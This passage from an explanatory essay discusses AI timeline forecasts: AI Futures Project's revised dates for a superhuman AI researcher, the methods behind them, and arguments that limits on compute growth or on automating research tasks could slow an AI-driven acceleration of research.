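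This avoids Yudkowsky's objection to relying on biology but not his objection that nobody knows the requirement. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what task length corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite length does.

AI Futures Project's forecast dates have moved in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model did, largely because the group expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update made only slight changes.

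Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's assessment implied AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

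They reached the 2027 date in several ways:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's judgment about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
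| Run the full model and keep only the cases with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

These methods are not fully independent, since most of them rely on about a year of data from Anthropic. The last one also filters the full model, which had given the observed speed-up a very low probability, so only a small, unusual set of cases remains. Updating this way is sound if one of those cases is right, but not if the model's structure is wrong. When Lifland and colleagues also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted date became later. They examined several explanations for the model's error but reached no strong conclusions.

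The revision shows how quickly a compute-based forecast can change when researchers measure the causes of progress instead of extending a past rate. A forecast that assumed a fixed halving time would have missed the speed-up entirely. The group included the feedback from AI to research but still didn't predict the speed-up, because it had set that feedback too low.

### The case for a slowdown

Compute may not keep growing at recent rates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario. They expected training compute and the human workforce to grow more slowly in later years, which would slow progress further unless AI made up for it.

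*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how slower compute growth would affect the length of tasks AI can complete. Its main model assumes that experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress and grows about as fast as training compute. Under these assumptions, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. When the model includes human labor as well, the growth rate of task length falls by about 45% instead.

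The size of this effect depends on whether researchers need near-frontier experiments, which is unsettled. If they do, a slowdown that affects training and research compute equally need not reduce the number of experiments they can run, because the compute each one needs would also grow more slowly. It would also be harder for AI to speed up research, since extra AI labor could not replace the experiments.

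Money was not yet an obvious limit in 2026. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. More revenue pays for more compute. Eightfold annual growth can't last long, though, because it would multiply revenue by about 500 in three years.

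Even if AI did all the research, a fixed supply of compute would make continued acceleration difficult. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, as in Cotra's example, r has to exceed 2. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests giving labor 70% of the weight, based on its share of American research spending, which lowers the threshold to about 1.4. Davidson's figure of 1.25 is below both thresholds. The threshold falls further if AI researchers become more skilled as well as more numerous, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models this improvement in skill.

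Tasks that AI can't do could also hold research back. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats research tasks as complements, so speeding up some of them helps less and less while others still need people. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* argues that this need not stop an acceleration if automation spreads quickly enough. METR reported no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

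A year of faster progress also can't show whether the pace will keep rising. Epoch AI tested capability data against several trends, including a straight line with a single bend and curves that keep getting steeper. Over a short period these trends can look alike, but they lead to very different forecasts for 2027.

Under the production function, a one-time gain in research productivity speeds up algorithmic progress only temporarily. Suppose that AI makes researchers ten times as productive overnight and then stops improving. In the earlier example, research effort and the rate at which methods improve both jump about 3.2-fold. But researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, so within a year the rate has fallen to 1.3 times its old value, and eventually compute requirements are again halving every eight months. The temporary speedup adds a little over a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic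 progress. Because training compute keeps growing at its usual pace, this brings the date of AGI forward by only about six months. To keep progress at the higher rate without faster growth in compute, AI's contribution to research has to keep growing.
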